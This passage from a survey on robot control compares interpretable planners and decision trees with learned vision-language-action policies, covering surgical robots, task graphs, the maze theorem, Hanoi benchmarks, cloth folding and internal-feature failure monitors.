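| Extract | Ring is in the gripper | Ring is off the grey peg |
| Move to red peg | Peg is within reach and free | Arm is at the red peg |
| Release | Gripper is closed | Ring is on the red peg |

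The trace also covers failures. When the first attempt to grasp the yellow ring failed, the monitoring software reported a fallen ring and updated the facts, and the solver produced a new plan. In another test, other rings occupied the coloured pegs, so the solver planned to put a ring temporarily on a grey peg first, although nobody had programmed that step. The plan left the green ring alone because that ring was already in the right place.

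Even the movements are fairly readable. Three people steered the robot through the task five times each, and the software fitted a formula to their movements. For an arm at position x with velocity v, the formula is

τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + Kf(s)

where g is the target, x₀ the starting point and τ sets the speed. K(g − x) pulls the arm towards the target like a spring, and Dv damps the motion. The function f contains the shape learned from the demonstrations. The quantity s shrinks from 1 towards 0 during the movement, and both the learned shape and the correction for the starting point fade with it. Only the damped spring is left at the end, so the arm settles at the target whatever shape it has learned. Terms that push the arm away from obstacles complicate this, but a neural policy offers no comparable argument.

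Planning took between 0.11 and 0.13 seconds in the three main tests. In the worst case, with four rings that all had to change arms, it took 1.78 seconds, or 8.64 seconds if the solver also had to choose the nearest rings first. Ginesi and colleagues don't report how often the robot completed the task, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is. Lighting and the small scale sometimes caused vision errors. The rings were also rigid and differed in colour, which makes them far easier to recognise than two similar tubes covered in fat.

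### Gallbladder surgery with a learned system

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, argue that logic-based methods and conventional end-to-end learning both struggle with long procedures on variable human tissue. Their system has two neural networks. Every three seconds, the upper network processes the five most recent endoscope frames and outputs the next task in words, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The flag determines which instruction goes to the lower network, which also receives camera images and generates about two seconds of movement at a time.

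The training data came from pig gallbladders outside the body. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same procedure, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations, divided into 17 tasks, from 34 such gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operators deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

SRT-H then completed the clipping and cutting on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports how often the upper network was right:

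| Output of the upper network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next task | 97% |
| Whether a correction is needed | 95% |
| Which correction, out of 18 kinds | 70% |

If the robot made just one decision per task, 97% accuracy would give it a 60% chance of getting all 17 tasks right (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). It did better because it reconsiders every three seconds, so it often corrects a wrong instruction before it matters. The robot can recover from a missed grasp this way, but it could cut the wrong tube within those three seconds.

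Eight successes are also limited evidence of safety. A robot with a 69% success rate would have about a 5% chance of completing eight procedures in a row. The organs came from dead animals, so there was no bleeding or breathing. SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than a surgeon, but Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so they could intervene, and that they compared it with only one surgeon.

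In 2022, STAR, Krieger's earlier and more explicitly programmed robot, performed laparoscopic surgery on a living pig using model-based planning and a hand-written state machine. According to The Robot Report, it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. SRT-H works from ordinary endoscope and wrist-camera images. The two systems performed different operations, so their results don't show which approach is safer.

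### Do the instructions count as a trace?

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* says the language interface makes SRT-H's decisions interpretable. The lower network receives its task through language instructions. Kim and colleagues report that this two-level design improved recovery from mistakes, which would be hard to explain if the lower network ignored the text. The claim of interpretability is therefore better supported for SRT-H than it would be for DeepThinkVLA, which performed just as well when gibberish replaced its printed reasoning.

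After an accident, such as the robot cutting the wrong tube, a log of the instructions would show whether the upper network had given the wrong instruction or the lower network had failed to follow a correct one. A surgeon could also correct the robot in words during the operation.

But the instructions are at best a partial trace. As with the subgoals of other hierarchical VLAs, the log wouldn't show why the upper network issued an instruction or what else in the images affected the lower network's actions. The wording can also hide an error. "Place second clip on left tube" identifies the tube by its position rather than its anatomy. If an unusual patient's cystic duct were on the other side, the log could look normal while the robot clipped the wrong structure.

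The upper network chooses from a fixed set of tasks, so engineers could still add a short program as a safeguard. It would block every cutting instruction until the log records the required clips. An assessor could check this program in minutes. It would prevent the robot from cutting too early, but it would also need a reliable way to confirm that each clip was properly closed around the right tube.

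Other recent work on learned surgical robots involves less risky decisions or no patient. *SurgVLA-Bench* tests VLAs in a simulator. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested learned policies that assist a surgeon by following the suture, and concluded that this was feasible. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. Neural networks recognised the stage of the operation and the surgeon's current action, and "transparent action selection logic" then chose the view. This is the same division of labour as in the bread robot. It suits camera control well because the surgeon notices a bad view immediately, and a bad view rarely injures anyone by itself.

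### Task graphs and a VLA

Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, propose putting explicit rules about order above a VLA. Their September 2026 study covers the handling of surgical instruments, not surgery itself. The rules take the form of a task graph, whose nodes are steps and whose links show which steps depend on which. Each node is

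vᵢ = (ℓᵢ, ρᵢ, Pᵢᵖʳᵉ, Pᵢˢᵘᶜᶜ, Pᵢᶠᵃⁱˡ, zᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the instruction, ρᵢ is whoever carries it out (the robot, a person or another machine), and zᵢ is the step's current status. The three P terms are conditions that the cameras can check: what must be true before the step, what shows that it succeeded and what shows that it failed. The system sends an instruction to the VLA only when the graph allows it, and adds every decision and observed change to a log that it can't overwrite.

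This would be a better trace than SRT-H's instructions because it would also record the conditions that allowed each step. A neural network would still produce the movements and much of the evidence that a condition is true.

So far, though, the experiments have tested a different part of the system. Chavan and colleagues trained a VLA on 231 recordings of a seven-step procedure with surgical instruments and tested ways of directing its attention to the right place in the image. They scored five of the steps in 25 trials per version, for a total of 75:

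| Version | Help with the destination | All steps | Choosing between containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a ring in the image, tested without it | None | 20 of 25 | 5 of 10 |
| Trained and tested with the ring | Ring drawn around the target | 25 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained to attend to the right area | "Left" or "right" in the instruction | 25 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The first version is a weak baseline because its instruction referred to the "highlighted" container, but nothing in the image was highlighted. Its score of 5 out of 10 matches the expected result of guessing between two containers. The third version's instruction named the destination, so its perfect score may be due as much to the words "left" and "right" as to the attention training.

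Chavan and colleagues say the broader pipeline still needs end-to-end evaluation. They plan to measure whether the robot follows the graph's order, detects completed steps correctly and recovers from failures. In an operating theatre, detecting completed steps may matter most, because a clip wrongly recorded as closed in the graph would allow the robot to make the cut.

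## The performance cost compared with deep perception systems

If fewer complications can justify using an opaque surgical robot, the case for interpretable controllers depends partly on whether they perform worse and by how much.

### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious disadvantage of interpretable controllers is a lower success rate on the same task with the same inputs. The inputs need to match because choosing an action is much easier from exact positions than from camera images. ICCTs, for example, roughly matched neural networks on most tasks, but both received exact positions from a simulator.

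An interpretable controller may also handle a narrower range of tasks. A short factory program might move one kind of part from a bin to a tray almost without fail, but it can't fold a towel. If a test covered only the bin task, the program would score higher than a VLA that does both tasks slightly less reliably.

Interpretable controllers also take engineering effort, because someone has to write operators, choose concepts or order the branches of a behaviour tree, often again for each new task. Learned policies need human work too, mostly to record demonstrations. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the demonstrations lasted 6.5 hours for folding clothes and about 16 minutes for picking up fruit.

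The remaining difference is in how much data and energy the systems need. *AIRoA-0* (2026) presents a two-armed system that learned from 16,151 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers. Collecting that much data would be unreasonable for a single task, but developers can use it for many. The bread robot needed only five recorded episodes, but it learned only to heat bread.

A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of good results on the others. A controller can have the highest success rate on a task because engineers spent months on that task, or use very little energy because it can't do any other task.

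### The argument over a trade-off

Many researchers assume that interpretability reduces accuracy. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) write that this concern leads many of them to build complex models.

The assumption is partly correct by definition. Let J(π) be the average score of policy π, Π the set of all policies and I the interpretable ones. The price of interpretability is

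max J(π) over Π − max J(π) over I

The performance cost of interpretability is the highest score any policy in a class Π can reach, minus the highest score an interpretable policy can reach. This cost can't be negative, because every interpretable policy also belongs to Π. But nobody knows either maximum for a robot that works from camera images. Experiments compare the best policies researchers have found so far, and that difference can be positive or negative. For example, a neural network that could in principle match a small decision tree may score lower because its training went badly.

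The evidence that interpretability greatly reduces performance comes from tasks such as Go, chess and Atari games, where neural networks play very well and nobody has found an interpretable policy that plays as well. Mansour and colleagues reply that such policies may exist but haven't been discovered. That is possible, but engineers building robots now can't use them.

In a 2019 article against black-box models, Rudin denies that there is generally a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data, so it applies to decisions like the bread robot's choice between five skills once the 11 values are correct, but not to the step of getting those values from pixels.

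### What the maze theorem proves

Mansour and colleagues, who include Rudin, proved that the price is exactly zero for one class of problems. Their mazes have k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions. The robot knows its position and moves one unit at a time along one axis, and every move costs the same until it reaches the goal. For every such maze, there is a decision tree that always takes a shortest route and has a depth of

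O(log k + 2^d)

which means that the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

In two dimensions, the maze could be a warehouse floor with rectangular shelves. The proof extends the edges of every shelf into lines across the floor and adds two lines through the goal. These lines divide the floor into rectangles, each either free or entirely inside a shelf. Mansour and colleagues show that there is always a shortest route that goes from the robot's position to a corner of the rectangle it is in, then from corner to corner to the goal.

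A standard shortest-path program can therefore compute the distance V(c) from every corner c to the goal in advance. From position s, the robot heads for the corner of its rectangle with the smallest value of

d(s, c) + V(c)

where d(s, c) is the distance to the corner along the two axes. The tree first finds the right rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares up to four corners.

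With ten shelves, there are at most 21 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about five tests per direction, and choosing a corner takes up to three more, for a total of about 13. With 1,000 shelves, about 25 tests are enough, but the floor could have about 4 million rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for nearly every free rectangle. A person could follow a single decision in a tree of that size but not understand the whole policy.

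The result also gets weaker as dimensions are added. For a seven-jointed arm with one dimension per joint, a region could have 128 corners to compare, and ten obstacles could produce 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, corners in total. Real obstacles aren't box-shaped when described by joint angles.

The theorem disproves the claim that interpretability always reduces performance. It assumes an exact map and position, so it does not cover robots that rely on cameras. The only noise it allows is a fixed chance that a move fails and the robot stays where it is. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of noise or to problems beyond mazes.

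### A concept layer that cost nothing in Go

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, measured how much a concept bottleneck reduces performance in Go on a small 7-by-7 board. He trained a neural network to play, then used a clustering program to sort its internal descriptions of the board into 64 groups. A new policy chose each move from the group number alone. It won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original network, so the bottleneck did not measurably reduce performance.

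The groups affect the moves. When Pravetz replaced a position's group with another, the policy chose a different move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. But the groups have no names, so a trace would read "group 16, therefore this move". Repeating the clustering from a different random start also grouped many positions differently.

GnuGo was a weak opponent on this board as well. Another of Pravetz's agents put every position into the same group, so its policy had only one fixed response, yet it won 98% of its games. Because an agent can beat GnuGo without distinguishing between positions, win rate against it is a poor measure of how much performance a bottleneck loses.

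The same method failed on the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The original network scored 15.1 points per life, while the version with 64 groups scored 0.3, no better than random play. Pravetz explains that the groups combine images that look alike but require opposite movements, depending on which way the ball is travelling. SCoBots avoid this problem by using several frames, so not all concept bottlenecks fail this way. Still, the result shows that the performance loss can range from none in one game to nearly the whole score in another.

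### A planner against a VLA

Duggan and colleagues compared the VLA π0 with their own system, which combined a symbolic planner with learned skills, on a robot task: the block version of the Towers of Hanoi. They fine-tuned two versions of π0. The end-to-end version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The guided version received one correct step at a time, such as "Pick the blue block", and moved on once a detector in the simulator confirmed that step. All three systems used the same two cameras and the readings from the robot's body.

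| | End-to-end VLA | VLA given correct steps | Planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings used for training | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

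The planner-based system did better on every measure, with less data. Its 50 recordings showed only single stacking moves, whereas half of the VLA's recordings showed complete three-block games. None of the training recordings included a four-block game. The planner generated the longer sequence from its operators, but both VLAs seemed to repeat the movements of the three-block game.

This is strong evidence that a planner suits a task with strict rules, but it is weaker evidence about planning than the success rates suggest. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate, the end-to-end VLA would finish

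0.87⁷ ≈ 38%

of its games and the planner's system 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%. The actual figures were 34% and 95%. Inaccurate picking and placing could therefore explain nearly the whole gap with three blocks, even if the VLA always attempted the right move. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to poor execution. It often retried a missed grasp but still didn't reach the right position. The moves weren't really independent, because games that got past the early steps usually finished, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

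The two systems differ in more than planning. The planner's skills receive block positions estimated by a detector trained for this task, whereas the VLA must infer everything from the images. Combining the same skills with a neural network that chooses the steps would have isolated the planner's contribution.

The guided VLA scored 0% even though it didn't have to do the planning. Duggan and colleagues call this unexpected because earlier work on π0 had found that breaking a task into steps helped. They suggest that the variety of examples for each command made the guided VLA's movements less precise, while the end-to-end version had partly memorised the game. The guided VLA succeeded on 59.6% of single moves, so it would be expected to finish only about 3% of games anyway.

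The guided version also shows that a correct plan can misrepresent what a robot does. In the four-block game, the instruction was to put the first block on the middle area, but the VLA tended to carry it to the right area, as in the three-block game. A log of the instructions would not have shown this error.

The training setup may have put the VLA at a disadvantage. The standard script for π0 converted the recorded actions as if they were absolute positions, although they were already relative movements. Duggan and colleagues kept this setting and report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. π0 also dates from 2024, and the comparison didn't include two newer models from its developer, Physical Intelligence: π0.5, released in April 2025, and π*0.6, released in November 2025.

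Fine-tuning the VLA used about 80 times as much energy as training the planner's system, but its 68.5 MJ is only 19 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3.80, compared with 5 cents for the planner's system. These figures exclude the energy Physical Intelligence used for π0's original training. The planner's system also needed people to label the transitions between states, and an hour of their time would cost more than the electricity for fine-tuning the VLA and training the planner's system combined. For a robot with a battery, the difference in energy use while running matters more. The VLA drew 115 watts on average and the planner's system 19, because only the VLA needs a graphics processor.

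### Can a general model do the planning?

Duggan and colleagues also asked three vision-language models to plan Hanoi games from pictures of the start and the goal. GPT-5 took about a minute per plan and produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest. The other two, small open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, never produced a valid plan.

The researchers conclude that such models aren't reliable planners. That was fair for these three models, but it may not hold for successors to GPT-5, which came out in 2025. GPT-5.5 wrote successful action sequences in most of Kamale and Berenson's trials, but on different tasks, so the two results don't show whether models are improving. In any case, if the domain is correct, VAL could reject the 16% of plans that are invalid, and the robot could ask for another.

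### Adding a readable plan to a VLA

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a readable plan to a VLA. Fixed grammar rules split the instruction into steps, each using one of seven verbs, such as "pick", "place" and "close". For example, "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes "pick up the bowl", "place it in the drawer" and "close the drawer".

A pointer marks the current step, and the VLA receives this step along with the full instruction. The pointer moves forward only if a small neural network classifies the step as finished and the gripper satisfies a simple rule. For "pick", the rule requires that the last command was to close the gripper and that the fingers are still a certain distance apart, which means something is between them.

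NS-VLA and the original VLA, called VLA-Adapter, use the same underlying network, which makes the comparison unusually direct. With five demonstrations per task, NS-VLA succeeded in 76.5% of attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and VLA-Adapter in 71.2%. On altered versions of the tasks, with changes such as different lighting or camera positions, NS-VLA succeeded in 51.8% of attempts and VLA-Adapter in 45.4%. In 100 trials each on a real robot arm, the success rates were 60% for NS-VLA and 40% for VLA-Adapter.

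The plan therefore didn't lower performance, but it is less clear how much the plan improved it. The 5.3-point gain on LIBERO is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, mostly because VLA-Adapter's results on the longest tasks varied greatly between training runs. NS-VLA also practised in the simulator after learning from the demonstrations, and without this practice its success on the longest tasks fell from 40.6% to 28.2%. Removing the part that tracks the plan while the robot runs lowered success by only 2.6 points.

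When Zhu and colleagues let VLA-Adapter practise without steps, it failed all 640 attempts and had no successes to learn from, so the steps may have made the practice possible. If so, the readable structure helps mainly during training, and a finished robot could do nearly as well without it.

The plan is also an incomplete record of what the robot does. In 68.2% of cases, the robot had finished the step when the pointer moved on, or finished it shortly afterwards. In the rest, the log was further ahead of the robot. The altered tasks, taken from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, include a reworded drawer instruction that ends with "make sure its closed". The grammar rules produced only two steps, "pick" and "place", so someone reading the plan would not have expected the robot to close the drawer. The robot still completed the task, presumably because the VLA received the full instruction.

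### Objects that nobody listed

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) considerably weakens the common objection that planners work only with objects and surroundings that engineers have described in advance. The system combines a task and motion planner with general-purpose neural networks that other developers had already trained. One network estimates depth from a pair of images, another suggests grasps, and a vision-language model names the objects and translates the instruction into a symbolic goal.

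For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the model had to find the right packets among similar snacks. It then produced a goal such as

On(crackers_left, tray_left) ∧ On(crackers_right, tray_right)

where ∧ means "and". A drinks can stood in front of one packet, so the planner added steps to move it out of the way.

TiPToP used no robot training data, and engineers can set it up on a supported robot in under an hour. Shen and colleagues compared it with a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations from the same type of robot. On real tabletop tasks and in simulation, TiPToP succeeded more often and finished faster on average. An outside team ran some of the tests on its own robot, which makes the result more convincing. On five of the nine tasks in a separate simulated pick-and-place benchmark, TiPToP also beat every VLA that hadn't been trained on data like the benchmark's.

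This is the best evidence so far that a readable planner can compete with a modern VLA on unfamiliar objects. The robot's engineers also avoid the expensive part of the work, developing general vision models, because they can download or call existing ones.

TiPToP still has a narrow range of actions, mainly picking things up and putting them down. Adding a skill requires writing new predicates, an operator and a controller, as Shen and colleagues did for wiping a whiteboard. The system also captures images of the scene only once, before it carries out the whole plan. Most of its failures came from grasps that slipped during execution. π0.5 receives new images throughout and could react to a slip. Capturing the scene only once would probably be a serious handicap in a full bin, where removing any object can shift the others, although the system could take a new picture after each pick.

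Shen and colleagues could trace failures to individual modules, which would be much harder with π0.5. But if the vision-language model confused two brands of crackers, the plan would be logically correct but apply to the wrong packets.

### Cloth and unfamiliar homes

Learned policies have their clearest advantage when predicates are hard to define. A single predicate can record whether a cup is on a tray, but a crumpled shirt can lie on a table in countless ways, and a slightly misplaced corner can spoil the fold.

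VLAs and similar policies improved quickly at such tasks in 2026. *AIRoA-0* reports an average success rate of 78% on ten two-armed tasks, including folding a towel and servicing a robot vacuum cleaner. The tests took place at a site where nobody had recorded training data. Four other VLAs, including π0.5, averaged between 14% and 27%, even though the researchers tried many settings for each one and counted its best result on every task. VLAs differ so much in performance that an interpretable controller that beats one may lose badly to another.

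*FoldBack* (2026) describes a policy that folded unseen garments in 66.7% of trials, compared with 36.7% and 28.3% for two other learned policies. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used 37 hours of robot recordings for four kinds of laundry, ranging from 21.9 hours for shirts to 3.0 for towels. The team collected the shirt data first and the towel data last, and the later garments needed less because the policy could reuse what it had learned. Handwritten operators can also be reused, but a person has to recognise that they suit the new task.

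A vision-language-action model (VLA) placed first among 62 teams in the simulation round of a 2026 garment-folding competition and second in the final with real robots. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes how the network also predicts its progress and chance of success, and how the robot uses these predictions to detect failures. Larchenko calls the paper an engineering case study and doesn't claim to know which parts of the system were necessary.

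Deep perception systems are also handling a wider range of objects and places. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that a VLA scored 82.5% on a multi-step task under changed conditions, compared with 47.5% for a version without the same preparatory training, though each task had only ten trials. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that the company's model can follow instructions in homes it hasn't seen and use various kitchen appliances. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included*, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had no folding data. The company says experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task by remote control.

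These are Physical Intelligence's own results, and useful work at home still involves people. In an account that Physical Intelligence published, a laundry-folding business that uses the company's models reports fewer interventions by its remote staff, among other improvements.

None of this measures how much performance a controller loses by being interpretable, because *AIRoA-0* and *FoldBack* compare their policies only with other learned policies. The direct comparisons with planners used blocks and other solid objects on tables. Albinhassan and colleagues' planner did very well in simulated homes, but in those simulators opening a fridge takes a single command. How an interpretable controller would do on *AIRoA-0*'s ten tasks is unknown.

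A laundry robot would likely use readable steps to call learned skills. *DeMaVLA*'s robot has to take a garment from a basket, spread it out and fold it, and a small behaviour tree could manage that sequence. The tree might reduce performance only slightly, but it wouldn't explain much either, because nearly everything that can go wrong with a shirt happens while the robot is spreading it out, and the trace would show only that this skill had failed.

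### Reading the inside of a VLA

Another option is to keep the deep policy and interpret its internal activations. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried this on three VLAs, including π0.5. Their method, MIND, doesn't change the policy while it runs, so it doesn't directly reduce performance.

A VLA's activations are hard to read because each number mixes many quantities. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each list of activations x from a few features. The reconstruction is

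x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the pattern for feature i, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features are zero at any moment.

Ahmed and colleagues listed concepts before looking at any features. Some concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe what the robot is about to do, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and kept the name only if this held at least 90% of the time in new attempts. On a physical robot running π0.5, some features passed this test for both kinds of concept, but no individual activations did.

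A feature's name shows that the feature and a concept occur together, but not that the policy uses the feature. The researchers therefore fixed some features at a high value while the robot moved in simulation. In OpenVLA, an older model, this pushed the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts.

In π0.5, raising the feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The share was 48% when random features were raised instead, so the named feature clearly mattered. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to a wrong name. The reversal still makes the robot harder to correct, because an engineer can't rely on a feature's name to predict the effect of raising it, as they can with "bread inside microwave" in the bread robot's tree.

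The named features were useful for predicting failures. Ahmed and colleagues trained a simple monitor on them and measured how often it gave a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For π0.5 in simulation, this monitor scored 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used all the activations. It also raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6%.

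On the physical robot, the same kind of monitor scored 0.70 on placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 on stacking cups. Neither result was clearly better than chance. Another version, which the researchers had chosen in advance, caught eight of the 11 failures at the stove, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. The operator stopped failing attempts quickly, which left little data from each failure to train the monitors.

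Explaining the failures was harder. A language model used the record of active features to write a short note on each failure. The notes gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA, about a third of the simulated cases with π0.5, and 3 of 8 cases at the real stove.

A note from MIND can look much like a decision trace. If the feature "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" isn't, MIND produces a note that the robot decided to close the gripper too early. This is more informative than a video of a gripper closing on air, but an inactive feature is weak evidence that π0.5 lacked the information. On the physical robot, a separate test could read every concept on the list from the activations, so π0.5 may have had the information about the bowl in a form that the named feature didn't capture.

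The calculation behind the note also explains the alarm rather than the robot's action. The monitor's score is a sum of weighted values, so engineers can state exactly how much each named feature contributed to it. The arm's movement can't be broken down this way because it comes from all of π0.5's activations, including many without names. An engineer can search the bread robot's tree for every combination of values that leads to "open the microwave". With π0.5, MIND can show which named features were active when the gripper closed, but it can't list the conditions under which the gripper will close next time.
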